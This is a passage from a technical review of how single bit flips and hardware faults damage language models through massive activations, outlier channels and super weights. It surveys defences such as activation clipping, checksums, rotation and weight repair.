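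Because of sinks, the effect of a fault depends on which token it hits. A small attention weight usually dilutes an error in an ordinary token's value vector, but an error in the sink's value vector can reach later tokens almost undiminished. A fault could also create a false sink. If it puts a spike on an ordinary token in a coordinate where the model's large activations normally appear, that token's key may resemble the sink's and attract attention from the same heads. A spike in any other coordinate would produce a key unlike any the heads encountered in training. None of these studies injected hardware faults, so these effects remain predictions.

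### Why does training produce spikes?

Attention sinks partly explain these enormous activations, but each can occur without the other. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a model with a strong sink on the first token but much smaller vectors than usual. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, its sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but its largest activation grew tenfold to 38,470. If large activations existed only to create sinks, they should have shrunk as well.

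*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues more broadly that models use large entries to rescale their activations, because RMSNorm shrinks the rest of a vector that contains one. The paper tested this idea in a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters. In one version, which had an extra learned scale for each coordinate, spikes surged during the first tenth of training, then diminished as some of these scales grew large enough to do the rescaling instead. Another version, called GatedNorm, had a gate that could rescale the activations directly, and the early surge never appeared.

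The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also contributes. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites work that identifies adaptive optimisers, which choose a separate step size for each weight, as the main cause of large outliers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated the effect of one more step of AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser, on their trained model and found that it would enlarge the massive activations at every layer. Most of the increase came from the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, while weight decay counteracted it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise found that switching off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse.

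The optimiser and the need for rescaling are compatible explanations. Large activations could be useful for quieting attention heads or rescaling vectors, while the optimiser and weight decay influence how large they become. Growth beyond a certain size may have no use, since it barely changes the spike's value after normalisation.

### Models trained without spikes

Several changes to the architecture remove most of the spike at little or no cost in perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained these seven-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each:

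| Architecture | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each layer's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

Output normalisation doesn't guarantee small activations. Gemma 3 normalises its layers' outputs, but its massive activations exceeded the float16 limit of 65,504, so Owen and colleagues had to run its models in float32. RMSNorm limits a vector's size but then applies a learned gain, which can be large enough to make the output enormous again. OLMo-2 also normalises its layers' outputs and has no massive activations, so whether a model has them must depend on other factors too.

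A different approach gives attention an explicit alternative to the sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues added one learned key and one learned value to each head of GPT-2. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard version. Owen and colleagues reproduced the reduction in GPT-2, but their model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the method did not reduce the largest activation.

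They compared it with other methods on the same Llama model. Target Variance Rescaling periodically rescales the weights during training to keep their spread under control:

| Method, as tested by Owen and colleagues | Largest activation | Median | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
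| Target Variance Rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Rescaling with learned key and value | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |

The formal definition of a massive activation gives odd results here. Owen and colleagues count rescaling alone as only a partial success because it leaves an activation of 235, which is more than 1,000 times the median. By the same rule, the learned key and value should count as a success, because the activation of 1,512 is only about 490 times the median, yet Owen and colleagues rightly count this as a failure. For fault tolerance, an activation's absolute size matters as well as its ratio to the median, because a wrong weight is multiplied by the activation.

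Changing the optimiser can also help prevent outliers. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training replaces AdamW with Muon and makes two other changes, because Muon alone did not remove the outliers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes the resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on one trillion tokens, as the first production-scale language model without extreme outliers. It reports no loss of efficiency or performance. By contrast, GatedNorm adds less than 3% to the model's response time, and attention gates need extra memory during training.

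### Outlier channels extend across many tokens

A massive activation is one number on one token, whereas an outlier channel is a coordinate that is large on many tokens, usually by a much smaller margin. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for outlier channels by searching for coordinates that exceeded 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found ten in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates contained the massive activations.

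An extreme example occurs in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that its channel 3848 is large at every token position throughout the first half of the network, up to five times as large as the next largest channel. They compare the channel to a learned constant, as Sun, Chen and colleagues do with massive activations. Without this channel, the model produces only repeated words.

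Llama-3.1-8B has almost the same architecture but no single channel that dominates in this way, so Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the difference to diffusion training. DREAM-7B, another diffusion model, started from the finished weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, and its layers still behave much like Qwen's. Diffusion training may therefore produce such a channel only when a model is trained that way from the beginning.

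The effect of a wrong weight depends on how many tokens have the large activation. If the weight is applied to a massive coordinate, its error is large on the first token and perhaps a few others, and affects the rest of the text mainly through attention. If it is applied to an outlier channel like LLaDA's, the large activation multiplies the error at every token.

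## When can a single weight or channel bring a model down?

A fault in one weight can ruin a model in two ways. The weight may multiply an unusually large activation, so even a modest error in the weight becomes a large error in the output. Or the model may depend on the weight itself, so losing it is enough to ruin the model. Both kinds of weight are very rare, which is why random faults reduce accuracy by only a few per cent on average, while one chosen bit flip can reduce it to zero.

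### Weights that multiply an outlier channel

An error in a weight changes the output by the error times the activation that the weight multiplies. In OPT-125M, a small Meta model, *Rotated Robustness* found an outlier channel with activations of about 6, while neighbouring channels mostly stayed below 0.2. A weight error of 0.5 therefore shifts the output by about 3 on the outlier channel and by less than 0.1 on most of its neighbours.

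The researchers found this channel by tracing failures back to individual bit flips. They stored the model's weights in INT8 and ran 500 trials, flipping each bit with a probability of 0.0003 in each trial. Perplexity stayed near its normal value of about 25 in most trials but exceeded 100 in 26 of them. In one series of 100 trials, it exceeded 100 five times and reached 6,442 in the worst case. Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits, but a single flip was enough to reproduce each collapse that the researchers traced. All the traced flips were in weights that multiply the same outlier channel.

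Larger models also collapsed occasionally at the same flip rate:

| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 860,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

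*Rotated Robustness* also verified one single-bit failure in each of three models. The flip raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. The faulty weight multiplied the channel with the highest peak activation in its layer in Llama-2-7B (of 4,096 channels) and Qwen2.5-7B (of 3,584), and the second highest in OPT-125M (of 768). This pattern is unlikely to be chance, but three hand-picked cases can't show how many other fatal bits lie on ordinary channels. The collapses disappeared when the researchers spread large activations over many coordinates, a defence known as rotation, which is better evidence that the outlier channels are responsible.

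But a large activation alone does not make a fault fatal. The affected layer in OPT-125M has 3,072 weights on the outlier channel. At a flip rate of 0.0003, about 60% of trials should have flipped the top bit of at least one of these weights, yet the model collapsed in only 5.2% of trials. It therefore did not collapse in at least nine in ten of the trials with such a flip. For a fault to be fatal, the rest of the model must also be sensitive to the particular output that receives the error.

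The channel matters most when the number format limits the size of the error. If a fault raises a bfloat16 weight to $10^{36}$, it makes no practical difference whether that weight is multiplied by 0.2 or 6. In INT8, the error is never much larger than the biggest weight that shares the scale, so the same factor of thirty can determine whether the model still works.

### Super weights

A super weight is a single weight whose removal severely damages a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, introduced the term after setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight:

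| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the super weight makes the model assign more probability to common function words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the removal, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

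Setting a weight $w$ to zero introduces an error of $-w$, so the output changes by $-xw$, where $x$ is the weight's input. In these models, the super weight multiplies one unusually large value in the feed-forward layer's wide inner vector. The product makes up most of a massive activation, which shrank by 75% in Llama-7B when Yu and colleagues removed the super weight.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the super weight is clearly connected to the massive activations. It is in the down-projection of the second block, the same layer that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified as the source of the model's spikes. It writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations.

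Yu and colleagues tested whether losing the massive activation explains all the damage. They removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, and report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because on two of the seven tasks the scores with the activation restored match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, restoring the activation recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. Much of the damage must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the super weight also affects every other token.

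The models that Yu and colleagues list each have one to six super weights, all in down-projections and mostly in the first few blocks. Fine-tuning two of the models to follow instructions didn't change the positions of their super weights.

These experiments remove the weight, which a bit flip does not always do. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by various factors, a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy, so the exact value isn't critical. But many bit flips would nearly remove a super weight. If its value is 0.8 in bfloat16, five of the 16 possible flips would cut it to a sixteenth or less. A flip in an ordinary weight usually does harm only when it makes the weight enormous, but a flip in a super weight can also do harm by shrinking it.

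### Why removing the largest weights often does nothing

A replication by Amazon researchers had mixed results. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed super weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had reported. All five models collapsed:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
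| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |

In five other models, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the researchers zeroed the two largest down-projection weights instead. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that not every language model suffers this kind of damage.

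The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers chose weights at positions associated with activation spikes in the first group, but chose them by size in the second. Yu and colleagues had already found that zeroing thousands of the largest weights does little harm even in a model with a super weight. The second group may therefore contain super weights that the researchers never removed, a possibility they partly acknowledge.

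At least one of those models probably contains critical weights. Zeroing the two largest weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no effect, but *SBFA* found many highly damaging bits in the down-projection of the model's second block, where super weights typically occur.

The replication does show that a weight's size is a poor predictor of its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them had no effect. A super weight matters because it multiplies a large activation and the model depends on the product.

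Low-rank compression can also lose a super weight. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, approximated the matrix that contains LLaMA-2-7B's super weight with lower-rank matrices. The standard method minimises the total squared error over all 45 million weights, so any single weight has almost no influence on the result. Recovering the super weight required a rank of at least 1,500, out of a maximum of 4,096. But they found similar results in a layer without a super weight, so this difficulty is not specific to super weights.

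A weight that produces large activations isn't always critical either. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) examined several mixture-of-experts models, all of which had activation spikes. When Wesel zeroed the weights that seemed to produce the spikes, only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its critical weights were in three experts that other researchers had already found to be essential. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open models have a few such experts.

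Even Qwen3-MoE still answered multiple-choice questions better than chance. The published examples of nonsense also come from an unusually random sampling setting, and at normal settings the damaged model often ended its reply immediately. Wesel suggests that the way Qwen3-MoE balances work between experts lets them specialise more, but did not test this. The difference between models is consistent with Owen and colleagues' finding that some models collapse without their massive activations while others hardly change, since a model that works without these activations shouldn't depend on the weights that create them.

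### Removing a whole channel

Conzelmann and colleagues removed the most active channel from the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B and from Llama-3.1-8B. Before the change, both models answered 83% of the questions in a small subset of GSM8K correctly. Afterward, LLaDA answered 0% correctly and Llama 79%. Llama's four-point drop could easily be due to chance because the test set was small.

Llama has several channels of comparable size, whereas LLaDA has one dominant channel. Llama's largest channel also changes at almost every layer, so removing one takes away much less of what the later layers receive. Llama may still need its massive activations, because Conzelmann and colleagues ranked channels by averages over many tokens and may have removed a channel that doesn't carry them.

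Yet LLaDA is more robust than Llama when small errors affect the whole model. When Conzelmann and colleagues compressed the weights to three bits with GPTQ, LLaDA's GSM8K score fell by only 1.8%, while Llama's fell by 64.7%. They attribute the difference to the large amount of redundant information in LLaDA's other channels. A model can therefore tolerate widespread small errors well and still depend completely on one channel, and averaging over random faults would hide that dependence.

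### Average and worst-case damage

The random trials on INT8 models give a rough estimate of how rare fatal bits are. Suppose each collapse was caused by one fatal bit. If a model has $K$ such bits, each with a 0.0003 chance of flipping, about $0.0003K$ of the trials should collapse. The observed rates imply roughly 175 fatal bits in OPT-125M and 115 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the larger model, that is 115 out of 52 billion bits, so a random flip would have about a one in 450 million chance of being fatal. If some collapses needed several flips together, fatal bits are even rarer than this estimate.

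This explains how Sun and colleagues could find an average loss of only 2.28% from random faults while deliberate searches find single flips that destroy a model. *SBFA* searched for such flips in seven models and tested them on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test:

| Model | Bfloat16: accuracy before and after one flip | INT8 weights only: accuracy before and after | Flips in the INT8 test |
|---|---|---|---|
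| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% to 0% | 63% to 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% to 0% | 48% to 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% to 0% | 71% to 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% to 0% | 67% to 5% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% to 0% | 79% to 8% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% to 0% | 64% to 4% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% to 0% | 69% to 0% | 1 |

Guessing would score about 25%, so a loss of knowledge alone does not explain a score of 0%. The scoring requires output to match the correct answer exactly, and the damaged models had probably stopped producing valid answers. Each score is the most damaging result from three search attempts, measured on only 100 questions, but a fall from about 70% to zero is far too large to be chance.

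The search considered only flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so even in bfloat16 the damage did not come from weights of $10^{36}$. In the random-fault experiments, by contrast, the top exponent bit caused most of the harm. A fault can be fatal because the error is enormous or because a moderate error occurs in a critical weight. Checking for weights outside the normal range would catch only the enormous errors.

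The damage also carried over to other tasks. Flips chosen on MMLU reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to 0% on both GSM8K and SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. On the easier ARC science questions, Llama fell from 79% to 32% and Qwen from 83% to 41%.

No single component accounts for all the fatal bits. *SBFA* found 18 other fatal flips outside the down-projection in the second block of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the down-projection of the first block. In Gemma3-12B, the fatal bits clustered in layers 11 to 17 rather than the first few. The three single-bit failures in *Rotated Robustness* were in a value projection, a gate-projection and the first feed-forward matrix of OPT-125M, rather than in down-projections. Critical weights therefore occur in more places than the listed super weights, probably because adding an error to a weight can do harm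 where removing the weight would not.

A search can miss a bit that would disable a model if flipped. *SBFA* cites an earlier study in which flipping 500 chosen sign bits in Qwen-1.8B left its accuracy on SST-2 at 94%. On the same model and task, *SBFA* found a single flip that reduced accuracy to zero.

### The same positions in vision-language models

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model and training it further. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bit position that is critical in the original language model remains critical in the vision-language model. They converted the affected weight matrix to INT8, flipped one bit, and converted the matrix back to bfloat16.

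For each of three language models, five selection methods each supplied 64 suspect bits. Wang and colleagues tested every bit separately on 1,140 MMLU questions and measured how much of the model's accuracy it destroyed:

| Language model | Accuracy loss below 10% | Loss of 10% to 50% | Loss of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 bits | 83 bits | 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
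| Mistral-7B | 197 bits | 3 bits | 120 bits |

Even among deliberately chosen bits, 78% of flips did little harm. But Llama-2-7B is more fragile than it appears in the table. It answered only 47.1% of the questions correctly without a fault, so even if a flip reduced it to guessing, it would lose only about 47% of that accuracy and fall short of the highest category. With the most damaging selection method, 61 of the 64 flips raised Llama's perplexity above 1,000, but only one reduced its accuracy by half.

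Most of the critical positions were also critical in vision-language models. Wang and colleagues tested the same positions, without a new search, in three vision-language models built on each language model. Each of the 64 most damaging positions from Llama-2-7B cut accuracy on image questions by at least half in all three models built on it. Only one position cut accuracy that much in Llama-2-7B itself, but the difference is probably due to the test, since the image questions are open-ended and guessing scores close to zero. When damage was judged by perplexity, the count rose only from 61 positions to 63. For Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 positions cut accuracy by at least half in the language model, and 62 or 63 did in the vision-language models.

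This persistence fits Yu and colleagues' observation that super weights stay in the same place after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but apparently not which ones the model depends on, so an organisation that builds on an open language model probably inherits its weak points.

Accuracy alone does not reflect some of the damage. With one selection method, 14 or more flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half of the MMLU questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 10%. In vision-language models based on Llama and Mistral, damaging flips often produced the same output, such as a blank line, for most images.

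Gemma-2-2B and the vision-language models built on it were the least vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker activation outliers may be part of the reason. They did not test this, but results from larger Gemma models are consistent with it. Gemma-3-12B was the only model in the *SBFA* test that no single INT8 flip could push below chance on MMLU, although one flip was enough in the bfloat16 version. Owen and colleagues also found that removing massive activations hardly changed some models, including Gemma-3-12B.

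## What makes a model less sensitive to faults?

Most random bit flips do little harm. Most of the damage comes from the few that make a number extremely large, so the simplest defence is to limit how large a number can become. Other methods check the arithmetic, spread the model's dependence over more weights, or train the model to work despite errors. Every defence takes extra time or memory or reduces accuracy, and none protects against all faults.

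### Clipping large values

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) clips activations to a range measured separately for each prompt. It records the smallest and largest output of each protected layer while the model processes the prompt and produces the first token. It then scales these bounds and, from the second token on, replaces any output outside them with the nearest bound. NaN needs a separate test because it is neither above nor below any bound. An older method, Ranger, takes its bounds from earlier runs on training data, which users of a language model often don't have.

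The method protects a layer if no scaling operation or activation function follows it. Across seven models, three datasets and several kinds of bit flip in activations, it reduced silent corruption by 92.92% on average and increased running time by 3.42%.

The bounds take up 288 to 512 bytes. In a model with 32 blocks and four protected layers per block, storing one minimum and one maximum per layer in float16 would take exactly 512 bytes, so each pair of bounds seems to apply to a whole layer rather than to a single coordinate.

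A single bound per layer gives less protection in layers where the model normally produces spikes. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward layer of block 2 normally outputs a value of about 2,500 on the first token. The model relies on that value, so the bound must be high enough to allow it, which also allows errors of up to 2,500 in any coordinate of any later token. A bit flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311 in a later token would pass unclipped and could shrink that token's other entries to nearly zero at the next normalisation. Leaving the first token out of the record would lower the bound, but clipping could then remove a legitimate spike on a later token, such as the first full stop if the prompt contained none.

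Few layers need a loose bound if the program clips each layer's output instead of the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, only the two layers that create and cancel the massive activations need one. The layers in between change the same coordinates by at most a hundredth as much, so bounds of about 25 might be enough there, whereas a bound on the residual stream would have to stay above 2,500 through most of the network. Separate bounds for each coordinate would be stricter still, because the spikes occupy only two of 4,096 coordinates. Storing these bounds for all 32 down-projections would take about half a megabyte.

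Clipping misses any error that stays within the bounds, such as a bit flip that reduces a massive activation to nearly zero.

It also leaves the first pass unprotected. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider the effect negligible because this pass takes little of the running time and tolerates faults well, but that depends on the task. In a multiple-choice test, the first token is usually the answer, so protection that starts with the second token comes too late. A fault in the first pass could also raise a layer's recorded maximum to 32,768, which would disable most of that layer's protection for the rest of the answer.

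### Checking a matrix product

A checksum tests whether the arithmetic was right, whatever the size of the result. Suppose the rows of $A$ are the activations of several tokens, $W$ is a weight matrix, and $Y=AW$. Adding up the rows before the multiplication must give the same result as adding them up afterwards. With $\mathbf 1$ as a vector of ones,

$$(\mathbf 1^\top A)\,W=\mathbf 1^\top(AW)=\mathbf 1^\top Y$$

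For example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $A$ add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying $(4, 6)$ by $W$ gives $(62, 72)$, which matches the column sums of $Y$. If a flip turns the 22 into 1,046, the second column adds up to 1,096 instead of 72, so the check finds an error of 1,024 in that column.

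A second check finds the row containing the error. The rows of $W$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by these sums gives 41 and 93, the correct row sums of $Y$. The first row of the corrupted $Y$ adds up to 1,065, again 1,024 too much, so the error must be in the first row and second column. Subtracting 1,024 from that entry corrects it.

The column check requires one extra row of multiplication, so its relative overhead depends on the number of tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, it requires about 0.1% more multiplications. During decoding with a single user, $A$ has only one row, so the check amounts to doing the whole multiplication twice. The row check needs much less computation in that case, because the weights don't change and the program can compute their row sums once in advance.

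Only the row check with precomputed sums can detect a wrong weight. If the 6 in $W$ becomes 70, the second column of $Y$ adds up to 328, and the column check also predicts 328 because it uses the same corrupted matrix. The stored row sums predict 41 for the first row, which now adds up to 105. The column check, which Huang and colleagues describe, would therefore miss memory faults.

Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the program has to tolerate small differences. Natural spikes increase the tolerance it needs. Bfloat16 stores numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 in steps of 16, so a massive activation of 2,500 can add a rounding error of up to 8 to any sum that includes it.

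### Which errors are worth correcting?

The usual response to a failed check is to repeat the multiplication, which wastes time and energy if the error was harmless. Xie and colleagues designed a circuit to avoid repeating it for harmless errors. The circuit compares the expected and actual sum of each column and counts the differences that exceed a threshold, which falls as the total error grows. It triggers a repeat only if the count exceeds a second threshold. The researchers set both thresholds by injecting errors and accepting a perplexity increase of 0.3 or an accuracy loss of 0.5%.

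The researchers wanted to save energy by running a chip at a voltage low enough to cause errors. In simulations, they lowered the voltage from the normal 0.9 V to 0.72 V for the key projection of OPT-1.3B. Perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it, which was just under the increase they had chosen to accept. The protection circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use.

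However, the key projection is one of the more resilient components. At its best voltage, the method used 23% less energy than earlier protection methods. For the attention output and the last feed-forward matrix, where errors do the most harm, the best voltage was 0.82 or 0.83 V, and the method saved only 2.4% to 3.4%. It also doesn't cover decoding for a single user, which typically runs on different circuits.

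Another way to reduce the computation spent on checking is to check only the sensitive components. Huang and colleagues checked the attention output projection and the down-projection, and prevented between 80.04% (Gemma on HumanEval) and 90.31% (Phi on GSM8K) of the accuracy loss. These layers account for 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic, but that figure counts operations and doesn't measure running time. The real saving could be smaller because checks also require extra memory reads, and memory speed already limits much of inference.

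Repeating a multiplication helps only if the second attempt is correct. Some of the defective GPUs at ByteDance made the same error every time, so a program that finds a second mismatch should move the work to another device.

### A check that spans attention

Ordinary checksums work for the matrix products in attention but not for the softmax between them, because softmax is not linear. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes one check for the whole operation. The method adds up the entries of each value vector and appends the sum as an extra entry. Attention then averages the extra entry along with the others, and the result should equal the sum of the output's other entries.

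Suppose a token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to the values $(2, 4)$ and $(10, 4)$, whose entries sum to 6 and 14. The output is $(4, 4)$, whose entries sum to 8. The extra entry is $0.75\times6+0.25\times14$, which is also 8.

This check can miss a wrong attention weight, because the output and the extra entry use the same weights. If a fault swaps the two weights, the output becomes $(8, 4)$, which adds up to 12. The extra entry becomes $0.25\times6+0.75\times14$, which is also 12, so the check passes even though the output is wrong. An error in a query, a key or a score could go undetected in the same way, so the product of queries and keys still needs its own check.

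The measured detection rates are hard to reconcile with this algebra, which implies that many of the faults in the query registers should have gone undetected. Titopoulos and colleagues flipped random bits in the registers of a simulated attention accelerator, including those that hold the queries. They report that the check detected between 96.9% and 98.9% of the faults and missed at most 0.5%. The rest were false alarms caused by faults in the checking circuit. The researchers did not measure how the missed faults affected a model's answers.

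Some of the missed faults produced NaN. A test for whether the difference exceeds a tolerance is false for NaN, so it doesn't detect the error. Testing instead whether the difference is within the tolerance, and raising an alarm if it isn't, would catch these cases with no extra overhead. On average, the checking circuit added 4.55% to the accelerator's area and 1.53% to its power use.

### Spreading outlier channels by rotation

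Rotation makes a wrong weight less harmful by changing how the model stores its weights. In INT8 models, the most damaging errors occur in weights that multiply an outlier channel. *Rotated Robustness* spreads each such channel over many coordinates with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, whose transpose reverses its effect:

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The program stores $Q^\top W$ in place of $W$ and applies $Q$ to the activations during inference. The output stays the same apart from rounding.

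The method builds $Q$ from operations that each turn a pair of numbers $(a,b)$ into $\big((a+b)/\sqrt2,\ (a-b)/\sqrt2\big)$, so $(10, 0)$ becomes about $(7.1, 7.1)$. Each further round doubles the number of coordinates that share the original value and divides the peak by $\sqrt2$. The channel behind the single-bit failure in Qwen2.5-7B reaches 141. Spread evenly over all 3,584 coordinates, it would contribute about 2.4 to each, so a weight error of 0.5 would shift the output by about 1.2 instead of 70.

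Rotation replaces a few fatal output errors with many moderate ones. If errors of a fixed size hit weights at random, the mean squared error in the output stays the same, because rotation preserves the length of the activation vector.

Multiplying by $Q^\top$ should also make the model less sensitive to a fault in a super weight. It spreads that single large entry of $W$ over many entries in the same column, so the model no longer depends on any one stored number.

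*Rotated Robustness* compared its method with three others by flipping bits in INT8 weights at a rate of 0.0003. QuaRot applies a similar rotation to all channels and was originally designed to make quantisation more accurate. FaR rewires vulnerable connections so that others share their role. RADAR stores a short signature for each group of 512 weights and suppresses any group that no longer matches. The results for Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 trials were:

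| Method | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity | Extra time in prefill | Extra time in decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 32,500 | – | – |
| *Rotated Robustness* | 0% | 8.43 | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| QuaRot | 0% | 8.39 | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| FaR | 0% | 11.38 | 434% | 118% |
| RADAR | 100% | 299,000 | 4.4% | 123% |

(An earlier version of the paper reports that the collapse rate fell from 3.15% to 0.00%.) With no collapses in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, far below 3.4%. The general-purpose rotation worked equally well, so the new method's main advantage is its lower overhead during prefill. The times for FaR and RADAR come from new GPU implementations, and either method might run faster with more optimisation.

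Another experiment supports the view that the outlier channels are responsible. After 100 deliberately chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 when the most active channels received the most mixing, but 181,000 when the same amount of mixing was assigned to channels at random.

The method covers only INT8 weights in the linear layers. It leaves out the scale factors, the embeddings and the normalisation gains, because per-coordinate gains no longer work once the coordinates are mixed. It would also do little for bfloat16 weights, where a bit flip can cause an error so large that the size of the activation hardly matters.

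### Cheaper changes to inference

Huang and colleagues tested whether integers could protect a float16 model if only the most sensitive layers used them. They converted the inputs and weights of Phi's down-projections to INT8, multiplied them as integers, and converted the results back. The faults were bit flips in activations during the first-token pass:

| | ARC, no fault | ARC, with fault | BoolQ, no fault | BoolQ, with fault |
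|---|---|---|---|---|
| All float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| INT8 down-projections | 84.39% | 83.01% | 82.93% | 81.74% |

The mixed model loses much less accuracy when a fault occurs, but it's slightly less accurate the rest of the time. It is more accurate overall on ARC only if at least 39% of answers suffer such a fault, and on BoolQ only if at least 31% do. Real faults are far rarer, so reliability alone does not justify the change. A model that already uses INT8 for speed gets the protection without losing any more accuracy.

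A second measure generates the first token twice. After prefill, the program runs the last prompt token through the model again, using the stored keys and values, and compares the two tokens. If they differ, it discards the work and starts again. Huang and colleagues report that this caught 82.20% of the harmful computation faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%. The comparison needs greedy decoding or another deterministic method, because random sampling could produce two different tokens without a fault.

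Both attempts read the same KV cache, so an error stored there during prefill can make both choose the same wrong token. This could account for most of the missed faults. Averaged across the three models on BoolQ, first-token faults cause about 82% of the combined accuracy loss if prefill and first-token generation receive equally many faults. That is close to the share the method caught, which would be expected if it caught nearly all the harmful first-token faults and almost none from prefill. On a real chip, most faults would occur during prefill because it involves far more arithmetic, so the method might catch a much smaller share. A wrong weight would also affect both attempts.

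Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped. With first-token faults, Phi scored 78.46% on ARC without examples and 81.76% with ten, while its fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable. But a longer prompt requires more computation, which gives faults more chances to occur.

### Finding and repairing corrupted weights

A corrupted weight is easier to repair than a corrupted activation, because the correct value still exists in the model file. The program only has to detect the error, locate it and reload that part of the model. *BitFlipScope* scales each block's contribution up and down, which can narrow the search to one block. A signature for each group of weights narrows it further, to 512 weights in the RADAR configuration tested here.

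RADAR failed in every trial because it suppresses damaged groups of weights instead of reloading them. A group of 512 INT8 weights has 4,096 bits, so at a flip rate of 0.0003 about 71% of groups contain at least one flipped bit. Suppressing even most of these removes a large part of the model. If only one bit in the model flipped, RADAR would suppress one group, which should usually be harmless unless the group contains a critical weight.

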